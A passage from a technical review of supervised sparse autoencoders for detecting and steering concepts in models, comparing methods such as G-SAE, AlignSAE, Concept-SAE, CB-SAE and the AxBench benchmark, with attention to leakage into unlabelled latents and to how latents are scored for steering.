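$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}\,d$$

This avoids damage from reconstruction errors. To reduce toxicity, $\alpha$ was $-0.4$, so the added vector was 40% as long as the activation. Training can leave a decoder direction short when free latents take over most of the concept, but the scaling makes the added vector as long as it would be for any other direction. If the short direction points partly the wrong way, the scaling enlarges that error too.

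Härle and colleagues measured success rate as the average of a concept score and a language quality score from a judge model. One of their baselines, DiffVec, steers with a difference vector computed from labelled examples.

| | Toxicity | Shakespearean style | Both at once | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| DiffVec | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Plain SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
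| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

G-SAE beat the plain SAE on all four tasks. It beat DiffVec by 0.01 on toxicity and by wider margins on style and privacy, and tied with it when steering on toxicity and style together. G-SAE's continuations also won pairwise comparisons scored by a judge model. The method also worked on other models. In the largest, Llama 3 70B, it removed 86% of the toxicity but worsened grammar and spelling by 12%, compared with about 1% in the 8B and 9B models.

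Härle and colleagues credit the toxicity result to a factor that adapts the steering strength to how much of the concept is already present. By their own description, that factor is fixed at 1 when there is only one concept, so it can't explain the result for toxicity alone. It could matter for privacy, where 24 concepts compete.

G-SAE's leads over DiffVec may also come from using more labels. G-SAE trained on whole datasets for 100 epochs, while DiffVec used 120 examples for toxicity, 192 for privacy and only 20 for style, where G-SAE led by 0.06. In the two-number case above, with ten examples of each kind, each coordinate of the difference in means would have a standard error of $\sqrt{1/10+1/10}\approx0.45$, against a true difference of 1. A vector that noisy will steer worse than one computed from thousands of examples, whichever method is better in principle.

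| Method | Compared with for detection | Compared with for steering | Linear probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR | Plain SAE | Plain SAE | No | No |
| M-SCAR | Plain SAE, SCAR | Unsteered model | No | No |
| G-SAE | Plain SAEs | Unsteered model, plain SAE, DiffVec and three others | No | For steering only, from few examples |

No one has therefore tested whether these reserved latents do better than the two vectors they resemble in the simple case. Researchers could do so with little compute by fitting a logistic probe to G-SAE's training labels at the same block and comparing it with the encoder row, then computing the difference in means from all of those labels and comparing it with the decoder direction. Both baselines were already familiar when G-SAE appeared, since Wu and Arora's *AxBench*, which Härle and colleagues cite, scores them beside SAEs.

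## Keeping a labelled concept out of the remaining latents

A label loss controls when the reserved latent fires, but not how much of the concept its decoder direction adds to the reconstruction, so the free latents may add the rest. This leakage doesn't affect detection with the reserved latent, but it weakens steering.

In the two-number example above, a free latent that fired on exactly the same comments as the reserved one could take over part of the reserved latent's decoder direction without changing the reconstruction. Both latents take the value 1 on toxic comments. The table shows what happens to the average toxic comment, $(1,0)$, where the second number reflects informality, when the team switches off the reserved latent.

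| Reserved latent's decoder direction | Free latent's decoder direction | Average toxic comment with the reserved latent off |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$, the clean average |
| $(0.5,0)$ | $(0.5,0)$ | $(0.5,0)$ |
| $(0.1,0.5)$ | $(0.9,-0.5)$ | $(0.9,-0.5)$ |

In the last row, most of the hostility remains and the comments become unusually formal. To bring the first number to zero, the team would have to subtract ten times the reserved latent's direction, which would also shift the second number by five standard deviations.

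A sparsity penalty would tend to switch off a free latent that only duplicated the reserved one, but leakage can also involve latents needed for reconstruction. Suppose every toxic comment contains an insult, a threat or a slur, and the SAE has a free latent for each. The toxicity direction can be in the reserved latent's decoder vector, or each free latent's decoder vector can include a copy of it. The same latents fire with the same values in both cases, so the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty are also the same.

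Concept bottleneck models predict a set of named concepts from the input and base their final answer on those predictions alone. Research on these models mostly uses "leakage" to mean that the concept units encode information unrelated to their concepts, which is the opposite of a labelled concept getting into the remaining latents. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes this problem, and one explanation it cites is that the bottleneck is too small for everything in the input. The proposed remedy is to add units without labels. The free latents of an SAE likewise hold unlabelled information, which helps keep it out of the reserved latents, but they can also hold part of the labelled concept.

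### What decorrelation does to the decoder

One way to reduce leakage is to penalise covariance between the reserved latent and the free ones. If half the comments are toxic, the two latents in the table have a covariance of 0.25. To bring it to zero while the reserved latent still matches the labels, training has to make the free latent's average the same on toxic and clean comments.

Perfect decorrelation also determines the reserved latent's decoder direction. For given latent values, the best decoder directions come from a linear regression of the activation $x$ on those values. If the reserved latent is uncorrelated with every free latent, the free latents drop out of the equation for its direction. This leaves the formula given earlier for a single latent, which yields the difference in means when the latent matches the labels exactly. The team would then steer along a vector that it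 could have computed from the labels without an autoencoder.

Decorrelation distorts the reserved latent's direction when its concept tends to occur with another. Let $t$ be the direction for toxicity and $q$ the direction for politics, and suppose 80% of toxic comments are political but only 20% of clean ones are. An SAE with an accurate latent for each concept would learn the decoder directions $t$ and $q$, but the values of those latents would be correlated, so the penalty discourages this solution. With full decorrelation, the reserved latent's direction becomes $t+0.6q$, and using it to steer against toxicity also steers against politics.

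A free latent can also have zero covariance with the reserved one and still reveal the label. Suppose it is always 1 on clean comments and is 0 or 2, equally often, on toxic ones. Its average is 1 in both groups, but its value on any comment shows which group the comment belongs to.

### AlignSAE

AlignSAE, which Yang and colleagues released in December 2025 and later published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, includes this penalty. Training begins with 100 epochs on reconstruction alone, without labels. The next 500 epochs use the full loss:

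$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}+0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{decor}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}=-\log\frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_{r'}e^{z_{r'}}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{decor}}=\sum_{r}\sum_{j}\mathrm{Cov}(z_r,z_j)^2$$

In the label loss, $r$ is the correct concept and the sum runs over all the reserved latents. The loss is small only if the correct latent has a much higher value than the others, so it suits data where each example has exactly one concept. The second formula sums over every pair of a reserved latent $r$ and a free latent $j$. Yang and colleagues call it an orthogonality loss, although it acts on the latents' values, not their decoder directions. The sparsity penalty applies only to the free latents.

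For the answer loss, a small network takes the value of the correct reserved latent and predicts the first token of the answer. A single number can hold little information about that token, and the loss was still about 3.4 at the end of one run, equivalent to choosing evenly among 30 tokens. To the extent that the prediction works, the latent's value encodes part of the answer as well as the concept.

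Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small. They invented 1,000 people with six attributes each (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city) and trained the model to memorise their biographies and answer questions about them. The labelled concept was the relation each question was about, so "Where was Megan Kian Valencia born?" belongs to the birth city latent. The SAE read the activation at the last token of the question. They used two wordings of each question for training and two others to test whether the latents still worked on new wordings.

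Binding is the share of questions for which the correct reserved latent had the highest value. At layer 6, binding was 100% on test questions and 91.2% on the unseen wordings. At layer 0, it was 23.8% on test questions, compared with 17% for guessing.

They tested steering by swapping relations. While the model answered a question about someone's birth date, for example, they added the university latent's decoder direction to the activation. The swap counted as a success only if the model named that person's own university. At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time at strength 1, 84.7% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. Most of the failures at strength 10 were answers of the right kind, such as the wrong major when the swap was to major. Counting those as successes raises the rate to 87%. Strong steering therefore still changed which attribute the model gave, but it disrupted recall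 of the facts about that person.

The paper reports a success rate of 94.8% in its abstract and its discussions of two-step questions and applications, but about 85% in its results tables and the appendix on metrics. The error counts support the lower figure, with 154 failures in about 1,000 swaps at strength 2. A looser definition of success doesn't explain the difference, since counting every answer of the right kind would give about 96%.

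### What the ablations say about leakage

Yang and colleagues also trained versions with one loss removed. The table gives binding on the unseen wordings and the swap rate at the best strength for each version.

| Version | Binding | Successful swaps | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 91.2% | 84.7% | 2 |
| No decorrelation loss | 68.9% | 4.6% | 10 |
| No label loss | 16.7% | 5.3% | 0.1 |
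| No answer loss | 17.2% | 72.0% | 100 |

The second row is the best evidence that leakage matters in practice. Without decorrelation, the reserved latents still indicated the right relation for more than two thirds of the questions, but steering with them almost never worked. We would expect this from the small case if the free latents hold most of each relation's direction. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because binding also fell, from 100% to 71.1% even on the training questions. Fitting a probe to the free latents alone would measure leakage more directly.

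The last row is harder to explain. That version kept the label loss, which trains the reserved latents to identify the relation, yet those latents identified it no better than chance. Their decoder directions still produced successful swaps at a very high strength. The losses evidently interact during training, so the table does not measure the separate effect of each.

Skipping the first stage of training hardly affected binding on held-out questions, which was 97.0% without that stage and 95.4% with it. But skipping it raised the reconstruction error by 61% and made the free latents far more redundant. This supports Lin and colleagues' advice to add labels late, at least for the unlabelled part of the dictionary.

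It is less clear how much the labels worsen reconstruction. The squared error at layer 6 was 0.074, about 1,100 times the error at layer 0, but activations differ in size between layers, so this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the label losses. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with a plain SAE at layer 6 with a similar L0.

Yang and colleagues' check for side effects is also hard to interpret. They measured perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, on held-out questions and answers. Steering toward the correct relation gave a perplexity of about 3,438, which they describe as more than five orders of magnitude below that of the model without an SAE. The unmodified model's perplexity would then be above 300 million, but guessing uniformly among GPT-2's tokens would give only about 50,000. The measurement is probably dominated by something other than the effect of steering.

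The data also avoid the main drawback of decorrelation. Every person has all six attributes, so the relation in a question is independent of the person it concerns. In real comments, toxicity is correlated with topic, style and much else, and a penalty on covariance could distort either the reserved latent or the free ones. A larger test used 91 relations from Freebase, a database of general facts. Binding was 98.7% in training and 75.7% on unseen wordings and people, compared with about 1% for guessing. Yang and colleagues don't report swap results for this test, so it shows that the labels scale to more concepts but not whether steering does.

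### Two-step questions and the probe baseline

In a harder task, GPT-2 had to follow two relations in turn, for example to name the friend of someone who reports to Avery. The task had 20 relations and 60 people, and the prompt supplied the necessary facts. The model named the intermediate person, then the final one. The reserved latents identified the correct relation every time at both steps.

Steering was much less successful. AlignSAE's swaps worked 7.86% of the time at the best strength. A plain SAE's worked 1.5 to 2.7% of the time, about as often as naming one of the 60 people at random (1.7%). Yang and colleagues attribute AlignSAE's low rate to the structure of the task, since the model finds the second person by combining information from many earlier tokens, while the swap changed the activation at only one token in one layer. So even perfect binding with a decorrelation loss doesn't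 guarantee control.

AlignSAE also beat a linear probe in this task. The probe identified the relation almost perfectly, and Yang and colleagues steered with its weights, subtracting the row for the original relation and adding the row for the new one:

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha w_{\text{original}}+\alpha w_{\text{new}}$$

This is a weak baseline for steering because a probe's weights include corrections that don't belong to the concept, such as the one for informality in the two-number example. Yang and colleagues cite contrastive activation addition as the baseline's source, but that method steers with average differences between activations, not classifier weights.

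A fairer baseline for AlignSAE is the difference in means for each relation, computed from the same labels. The regression formula suggests that AlignSAE's decoder directions should be close to these difference vectors if decorrelation works well. If so, AlignSAE may have beaten the probe only because decoder directions are better suited to steering than probe directions.

### Concentration is not isolation

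Methods for removing concepts from image generators face the same problem, because a model may also lose things the user wanted to keep. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains an SAE with labels so that each object has one latent. Averaged over 20 objects, a classifier that used only the best latent did about as well as one that used every latent. One latent was therefore enough to identify the object, but the others may still contain the same information, as G-SAE's free latents did. A test for leakage has to remove the reserved latent and classify the object from the rest.

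*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses a contrastive loss that makes whole patterns of latents more alike for images with the same label and less alike for images with different labels. This is meant to let a user suppress dogs in a cartoon style without losing dogs in an ink style. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* instead uses a few labelled examples to tie a concept to a direction fixed in advance. Removing that direction barely affected features at right angles to it, but can affect concepts that overlap with it. Another way to enforce isolation is to train on interchange interventions, which copy latent values from one input to another and compare the model's output with the expected one.

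### Concept-SAE: fitting the labelled part first

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, train the labelled and unlabelled parts in separate stages. Their labels come from two other models. A vision-language model judges whether a concept such as "beard" is present in an image, and a segmentation model marks where it is. The first network learns to predict both from an image classifier's activations, giving a score between 0 and 1 and a spatial mask for each concept. After freezing it, Ding and colleagues train a second network to reconstruct the activation $h$ from the scores and masks alone. Only then do they train the free part, which has 36 units:

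$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{free}}=\lVert \hat{h}_{\text{free}}+\hat{h}_{\text{concept}}-h\rVert_2^2+\lVert z_{\text{free}}\rVert_1$$

Since $\hat{h}_{\text{concept}}$ is already fixed, the free part learns to reconstruct the remaining error, much like Koriagin and colleagues' residual SAE. In the small example, the labelled latent would account for the whole direction $(1,0)$ in the earlier stage. The duplicate free latent would have nothing left to reconstruct, so the L1 penalty would push its activation to zero.

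The order of training does not remove all leakage. A score and a mask record whether a beard is present and where it is, but not its color or shape. To reconstruct those details, the free units have to fire on beards, so they also reveal whether a beard is there. The paper describes the two parts as orthogonal, but none of its losses requires this.

Ding and colleagues' main test of separation measures the other kind of leakage, where unlabelled content enters the labelled part. They trained the labelled part on facial concepts only and divided its reconstruction error on the background by its error on the face, so a higher ratio means that it reconstructs faces better relative to backgrounds. In three layers of a small image classifier, Concept-SAE scored 1.40 to 1.47, while a rival method that represents concepts as vectors scored 0.98 to 1.02. The rival had labels only for whether a concept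 was present, so Concept-SAE's masks may explain the gain. The test also doesn't measure how much information about the facial concepts is in the free units.

They used the entropy of the concept scores, which is highest when the scores are near 0.5, to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the classifier. The AUROC ranged from 0.869 to 0.974 across two datasets and two models, beating six existing detectors, though only against one simple attack. The 0.869 is puzzling because the average entropy in the layer they used was nearly the same for ordinary images (0.185) and adversarial ones (0.186). A probe also produces concept scores, so a comparison with probes would show whether the autoencoder contributed anything to detection.

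They tested editing on faces whose gender the classifier had got wrong. They raised the scores for beard and Adam's apple to 1 for men classified as women, and lowered them to 0 for women classified as men. Many predictions changed to the correct label. Choosing whether to raise or lower the scores required knowing the correct label, so the experiment demonstrates control over the model but doesn't provide a way to find its mistakes.

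Masks also limit the method to concepts that can be located in an image, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Toxicity can't be located in a comment unless someone marks the offending words, as private information is marked in the dataset used for G-SAE.

### CB-SAE: pruning first and adding concepts afterwards

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* reverses the order. Its method, CB-SAE, first prunes a trained SAE, then adds labelled latents only for concepts that the remaining latents don't cover. The main SAE has 65,536 latents and reads activations from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

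Each latent gets two scores. The interpretability score measures how closely the latent's values across many images follow CLIP's ratings for a named concept. The steerability score measures the latent's effect on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers set the latent to a high value, ask LLaVA to describe a blank image in one word, and measure how close that word is in meaning to the latent's concept.

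Only 18.8% of the latents scored above average on both measures, compared with about 17% expected if the two scores were independent. An interpretable latent was therefore hardly more likely than any other to be good for steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* reports a similar pattern across 90 whole SAEs for language models, with a rank correlation of about 0.3 between interpretability and steering success.

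CB-SAE keeps the 30,000 latents with the highest combined scores and freezes them. It then trains the new latents with three losses. The first is a reconstruction loss, which includes reconstructing what the deleted latents used to contribute. The second trains the new encoder rows to match CLIP's ratings of each image, so nobody has to label the images. The third trains the new decoder directions so that passing the reconstruction back through the new encoder gives the same concepts.

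The paper reports average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across three combinations of models. The separate scores for each group of latents, from the version that steers LLaVA through CLIP, are less favorable. For this table, the paper measures steerability with all other latents set to zero.

| Latents | Approximate number | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
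| Original SAE | 65,500 | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted | 35,500 | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept | 30,000 | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added | 2,200 | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Complete CB-SAE | 32,200 | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The kept latents alone have a higher steerability score than the complete CB-SAE, and they account for nearly all of the gain in interpretability. Deleting low-scoring latents raises the average score without improving any individual latent. The added latents are useful because they cover concepts the user asked for, and the SAE had no latent for 27 to 45% of the concepts in two lists related to its own training images.

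The added latents have the highest interpretability score but steer worse than the kept ones. The paper attributes this to choosing the kept latents partly for their steerability and to the added ones covering harder concepts. Leakage could also contribute. When CB-SAE treats a concept as missing, no single latent matches it best, but several frozen latents may still carry parts of it. The reconstruction loss then leaves only the rest of the concept's direction for the new latent, the reverse of what happens in Concept-SAE.

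The third loss might not correct this, because it rewards a decoder direction that the new encoder can read back, which may differ from the direction that LLaVA responds to. In the paper's ablation, the loss improved steerability by 2.9%.

Pruning may also cause the other kind of leakage. Switching off a latent that scored low on both measures increased the reconstruction error about four times as much as switching off one that scored high on both. Much of what CB-SAE deletes is therefore important for reconstructing the activation. The new latents have to make up for this loss, which can push them to encode more than the concepts they are named after.

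The researchers also trained labelled latents for the whole list of concepts without an SAE, so there were no free latents that could represent the concepts. These labelled latents scored 0.238 on steerability, slightly above the 0.231 of the latents added to the SAE, though the 0.238 also covers the easier concepts.

### An autoencoder with no free latents

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, also use no free latents, and they drop the encoder too. They worked with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 and its prompt embeddings, the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of concepts such as blond hair, standing and holding a coffee cup, so they knew which concepts each prompt contained. Each concept has its own block of ten latents,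 which is zero when the concept is absent and takes the same learned values $y_k$ in every prompt that contains the concept. Training adjusts these values and the decoder to reconstruct the embeddings.

Let $S_i$ be the set of concepts in prompt $i$, and $W_k$ the part of the decoder that belongs to concept $k$. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}_i=\sum_{k\in S_i}v_k,\qquad v_k=W_k\,\sigma(y_k)$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU. Each concept therefore adds one fixed vector $v_k$, and training amounts to a linear regression of the embeddings on a table of which prompts contain which concepts. The ten latents per block do not make the model more flexible, because a single latent could produce the same $v_k$. El Harzli and colleagues suggest larger blocks as a way to separate concepts more finely, but in this version of the method they would make no difference to the reconstructions it can reach.

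The regression separates overlapping concepts if both are labelled. In the toxicity and politics example, it would recover $t$ and $q$ exactly if the team labelled both concepts. A regression with a constant offset and only the toxicity labels would give $t+0.6q$, which is the difference in means.

El Harzli and colleagues edit an image by adding, removing or replacing concept vectors in the embedding before the model generates the image. In one test, they changed brown hair to blond in combinations that the training prompts did not contain. They checked more than 50 images by eye, and the hair color had changed in every one. They note that hair color may be an easy case and that other parts of the image sometimes also changed. They did not compare the method with other editing methods.

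The method has no encoder, so it cannot detect concepts in a new activation. El Harzli and colleagues describe a version with an encoder but did not train it. That version multiplies the encoder's output by a mask built from the list of concepts in each example, so as described it would still need a list of the concepts in each new prompt.

The method also cannot discover new concepts, as its paper acknowledges, because every latent belongs to a concept listed beforehand. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that concept-based models cannot avoid leakage and should aim to control it. It counts steering with SAE features as a case of benign leakage, in which information outside a fixed list of concepts is useful.

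If the toxicity team removed the free latents, no other latent could contain part of the toxicity direction. But the team would then have no separate latent to inspect for a harassment campaign written in polite language. If the readers had marked some of the campaign's messages as toxic, part of its direction would end up in the toxicity vector. Otherwise, most of that direction would remain in the reconstruction error.

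## Using labels to choose which latents to steer

A team that only wants to steer may not need to train anything, because a public SAE may already have suitable latents. The toxicity team would score every latent on its labelled comments, keep the best one or the best hundred, and try several strengths on a few prompts set aside for tuning. It would then steer at the best strength and judge the model's replies to other prompts. In some methods, the labels also set how much weight each latent gets. (A related method works the other way round: it starts with a difference in means and uses an SAE to remove the parts that look unrelated to the concept.)

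### Scoring the latents

| Score for latent $i$ | Formula | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activation | $\bar z_i^{+}-\bar z_i^{-}$ | Labelled texts |
| Single-latent classification | AUROC or F1, using $z_i$ alone | Labelled texts |
| Correlation with the outcome | $\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,y)\,/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}$ | A grade $y$ for each of the model's own outputs |
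| Effect on the output | $M(x+\alpha d_i)-M(x)$ | A measure $M$ of the output, and extra runs of the model |

Here $\bar z_i^{+}$ and $\bar z_i^{-}$ are the latent's average values on texts with and without the concept. Their difference favors latents that take large values everywhere. *SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with the F-statistic, which divides the variance between the two groups by the variance within them.

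The correlation in the third row instead uses labels that mark the model's own answers right or wrong. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) has the model answer a set of questions and looks for latents that were more active while the model wrote the right answers. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) uses CorrSteer's rule to find latents related to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

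Only the last score involves changing a latent. The others describe what happens when nobody intervenes, so they can rank a useless latent first.

### A good detector that steers badly

Suppose the team has four toxic comments and four clean ones, and an SAE with three latents.

| Latent | Values on toxic comments | Values on clean comments |
|---|---|---|
| $a$: insulting words | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
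| $b$: an angry reply comes next | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| $c$: politics | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

The later layers produce an angry reply with probability $\sigma(-2+0.1a+2b)$. In the team's sample, the model replied angrily to the first three toxic comments and politely to the other five. The team then steers the model on a new, harmless prompt by raising one latent at a time to its highest value in the first table. Before steering, all three latents are zero on this prompt and the chance of an angry reply is 12%.

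| Latent | Difference in means | AUROC | Correlation with angry replies | Chance of an angry reply when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting words | 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 17% |
| Angry reply next | 1.5 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Politics | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 12% |

The insult latent detects insults perfectly and ranks first on both scores based on the comments' labels. But steering with it does almost nothing, because the later layers barely use it to set the tone of a reply.

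By using the correlation with the model's own replies, the team chooses the right latent here, but this result depended on chance. On the fourth toxic comment, the model had about a one in six chance of replying angrily. If it had, the correlation would have been 0.98 for the insult latent and 0.77 for the angry-reply latent, and the team would have wrongly chosen the insult latent.

### AxBench

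Wu and colleagues measured both detection and steering. They used 500 concepts at each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 (layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model). The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that expressed it, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary responses. The detection test also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For steering, each method altered Gemma's replies to ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths. A judge model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives 0. Half the instructions were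 used to choose the strength for each method and concept, and the score was computed on the other half.

| Method | Use of the labelled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains adapters on the positive responses | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
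| SAE latent chosen by its description | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by AUROC | Picks the latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing the latent with labels closed most of the gap in detection but did not improve steering. The probe, one of the best detectors, was the weakest steering method in the table, which fits the earlier two-number example. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, steered much better with the same examples. It is trained to find a direction that makes the positive responses more likely and is active on only a few tokens.

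These results support the claim in the paper's title that simple baselines outperform SAEs, although the lead varies by layer. The difference in means beat the described latent by 0.12 at layer 10 of the smaller model and by 0.13 at layer 20 of the larger one, but by less than 0.03 at the later layer of each model.

Two aspects of the data complicate the comparison. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a labelled method could learn to recognise the author as well as the concept. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, close to that of the best single latent. The concepts, meanwhile, came from descriptions based on the texts that activate each latent. These descriptions may accurately describe what a latent detects but still be a poor guide to the effect of increasing its activation.

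### Scoring a latent by its effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that SAEs did badly in this benchmark partly because it used the wrong latents. They give each latent one score for what activates it and another for how it affects the output.

Both scores start from a list of the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction would promote if it went straight to the model's output, skipping the layers in between. (Researchers call this projection the logit lens.) The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and turn the latent up sharply. They find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction and calculate

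$$S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{unsteered}},\qquad P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For any token near the top of the ranking, the bracket is almost 1, so the score is close to the rise in probability.

The output score uses no labels. The 20 tokens come from the latent's decoder direction, and the prompt is the same for every latent. The score can show that a latent pushes the model towards certain words, but not that the team wanted those words.

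One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Turning it up far enough makes the model write "school school school", as if it had just read "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up to a suitable strength makes the model write sentences about hair. In a sample of 100 latents per layer from both Gemma models, few scored high on both. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third.

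Even latents with two high scores can be awkward to steer with. Steering with one whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses", because the latent acted partly as if the word "contact" had already appeared.

Arad and colleagues then ran the 9B part of *AxBench* again and dropped latents with low output scores.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
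| SAE latents in the new run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing the filtered latents with the figures in the first row, but much of that improvement appears before any filtering. At layer 31, the new run alone raised the score by a factor of 2.8, and the filter raised it by a further factor of 1.2. At layer 20, the factors were 1.5 and 1.9. The new run used a different judge model, different instructions and a different set of steering strengths, any of which could explain the gain before filtering. These changes might also have raised the scores of ReFT-r1 and the difference in means, but Arad and colleagues quote those scores from the original paper.

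The original scores are averages over all 500 concepts, while the filtered scores cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter. Users have no latent for steering toward the other concepts. In the earlier sample across all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents.

A latent with a low output score may still be useful for steering. In the original benchmark, the difference in means worked better at layer 10 of the small model than at layer 20, although output scores that early are mostly near zero. A direction added early can change the reply through later layers without directly promoting any particular word. Toxicity may well work this way, because a reply can be hostile without containing any of 20 listed tokens.

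### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen combine labels with the output score. Their labels are the tags that users attach to questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For each post, they calculate the share of tokens on which a latent fires and predict the tag if that share is above a threshold. They then score every pairing of a latent with a tag:

$$\mathrm{F1}_c=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+w\,FP+FN},\qquad w=\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

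$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the true positives, false positives and false negatives, and $\pi$ is the share of posts that have the tag. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0=0.001$, so for a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10 and one false positive counts as much as ten false negatives. This favors latents that rarely fire on other topics. They discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best pairs.

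They tested the pairs on Gemma 2 9B, at layers 17 and 32, with much larger and sparser SAEs than the original benchmark used. They clamped the latent at each of 20 strengths and chose the best strength for each pair by cross-validation on 20 instructions. On several forums, the average came close to the LoRA reference, which scored about 0.6 in the original 9B tests. Prompting still worked better. They did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public SAEs.

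In one of their published examples, the model had a latent for alcohol turned up. It correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. This reply scored 1.5. In another, with a latent for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That reply scored 0 because it ignored the instruction.

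Better strength tuning probably doesn't explain the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen say that the original benchmark used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength separately for each concept. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their published descriptions, and they report results largely consistent with the original low scores. The improvement therefore seems to come from the new pairs of latents and labels.

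That could mean that the latents are better or that the concepts are easier. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the published descriptions, so a tag like "baseball" is evidently easier to work into a reply than many machine-written descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that the gap between SAE steering and prompting on the judge's concept rating also nearly closed with the tags. Easier labels would help both methods, so they would not obviously close the gap.

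The other baselines were not all tested under the same conditions as the SAE latents. Prompting was tested on the new concepts, such as "baseball", but the scores for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and the difference in means come from the original benchmark, where each method had 144 examples of a different concept. The SAE pipeline had whole forums of labelled posts and could choose the 50 tags that its latents matched best. The reply shows that some latents in a public SAE steer well and that labels can find them. It doesn't show that the best latent beats a vector computed from the same labels when a team has already decided on a concept.

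Removing the output score from the pipeline lowered performance only modestly. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen because the remaining steps depend only on when latents fire, and choosing latents by AUROC had failed in Wu and colleagues' earlier benchmark. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues had to choose a latent for every concept, however poor the match, whereas this pipeline kept only the closest matches.

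### What a score from observed text can establish

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that neither more data nor a better statistic can fix the problem in the toy ranking. Suppose two numbers in the activation are equal in every text, and the later layers use only the second. A latent that reads and writes the first number predicts the output perfectly, but steering with it has no effect because the second number does not change. No statistic calculated from ordinary text can reveal this, because the first number never changes alone in such text.

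The general proof uses the same idea. It adds a term to the function that the later layers compute. This term is zero on every activation that occurs, but has a slope in a direction in which the activations never vary. All observed values stay the same, so the correlation, AUROC and difference in means do too, but steering in that direction can now have any effect, depending on the slope.

A team with access to the model can calculate the slope. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of a latent as

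$$\alpha_i=\mathbb{E}\big[d_i\cdot\nabla M(x)\big]$$

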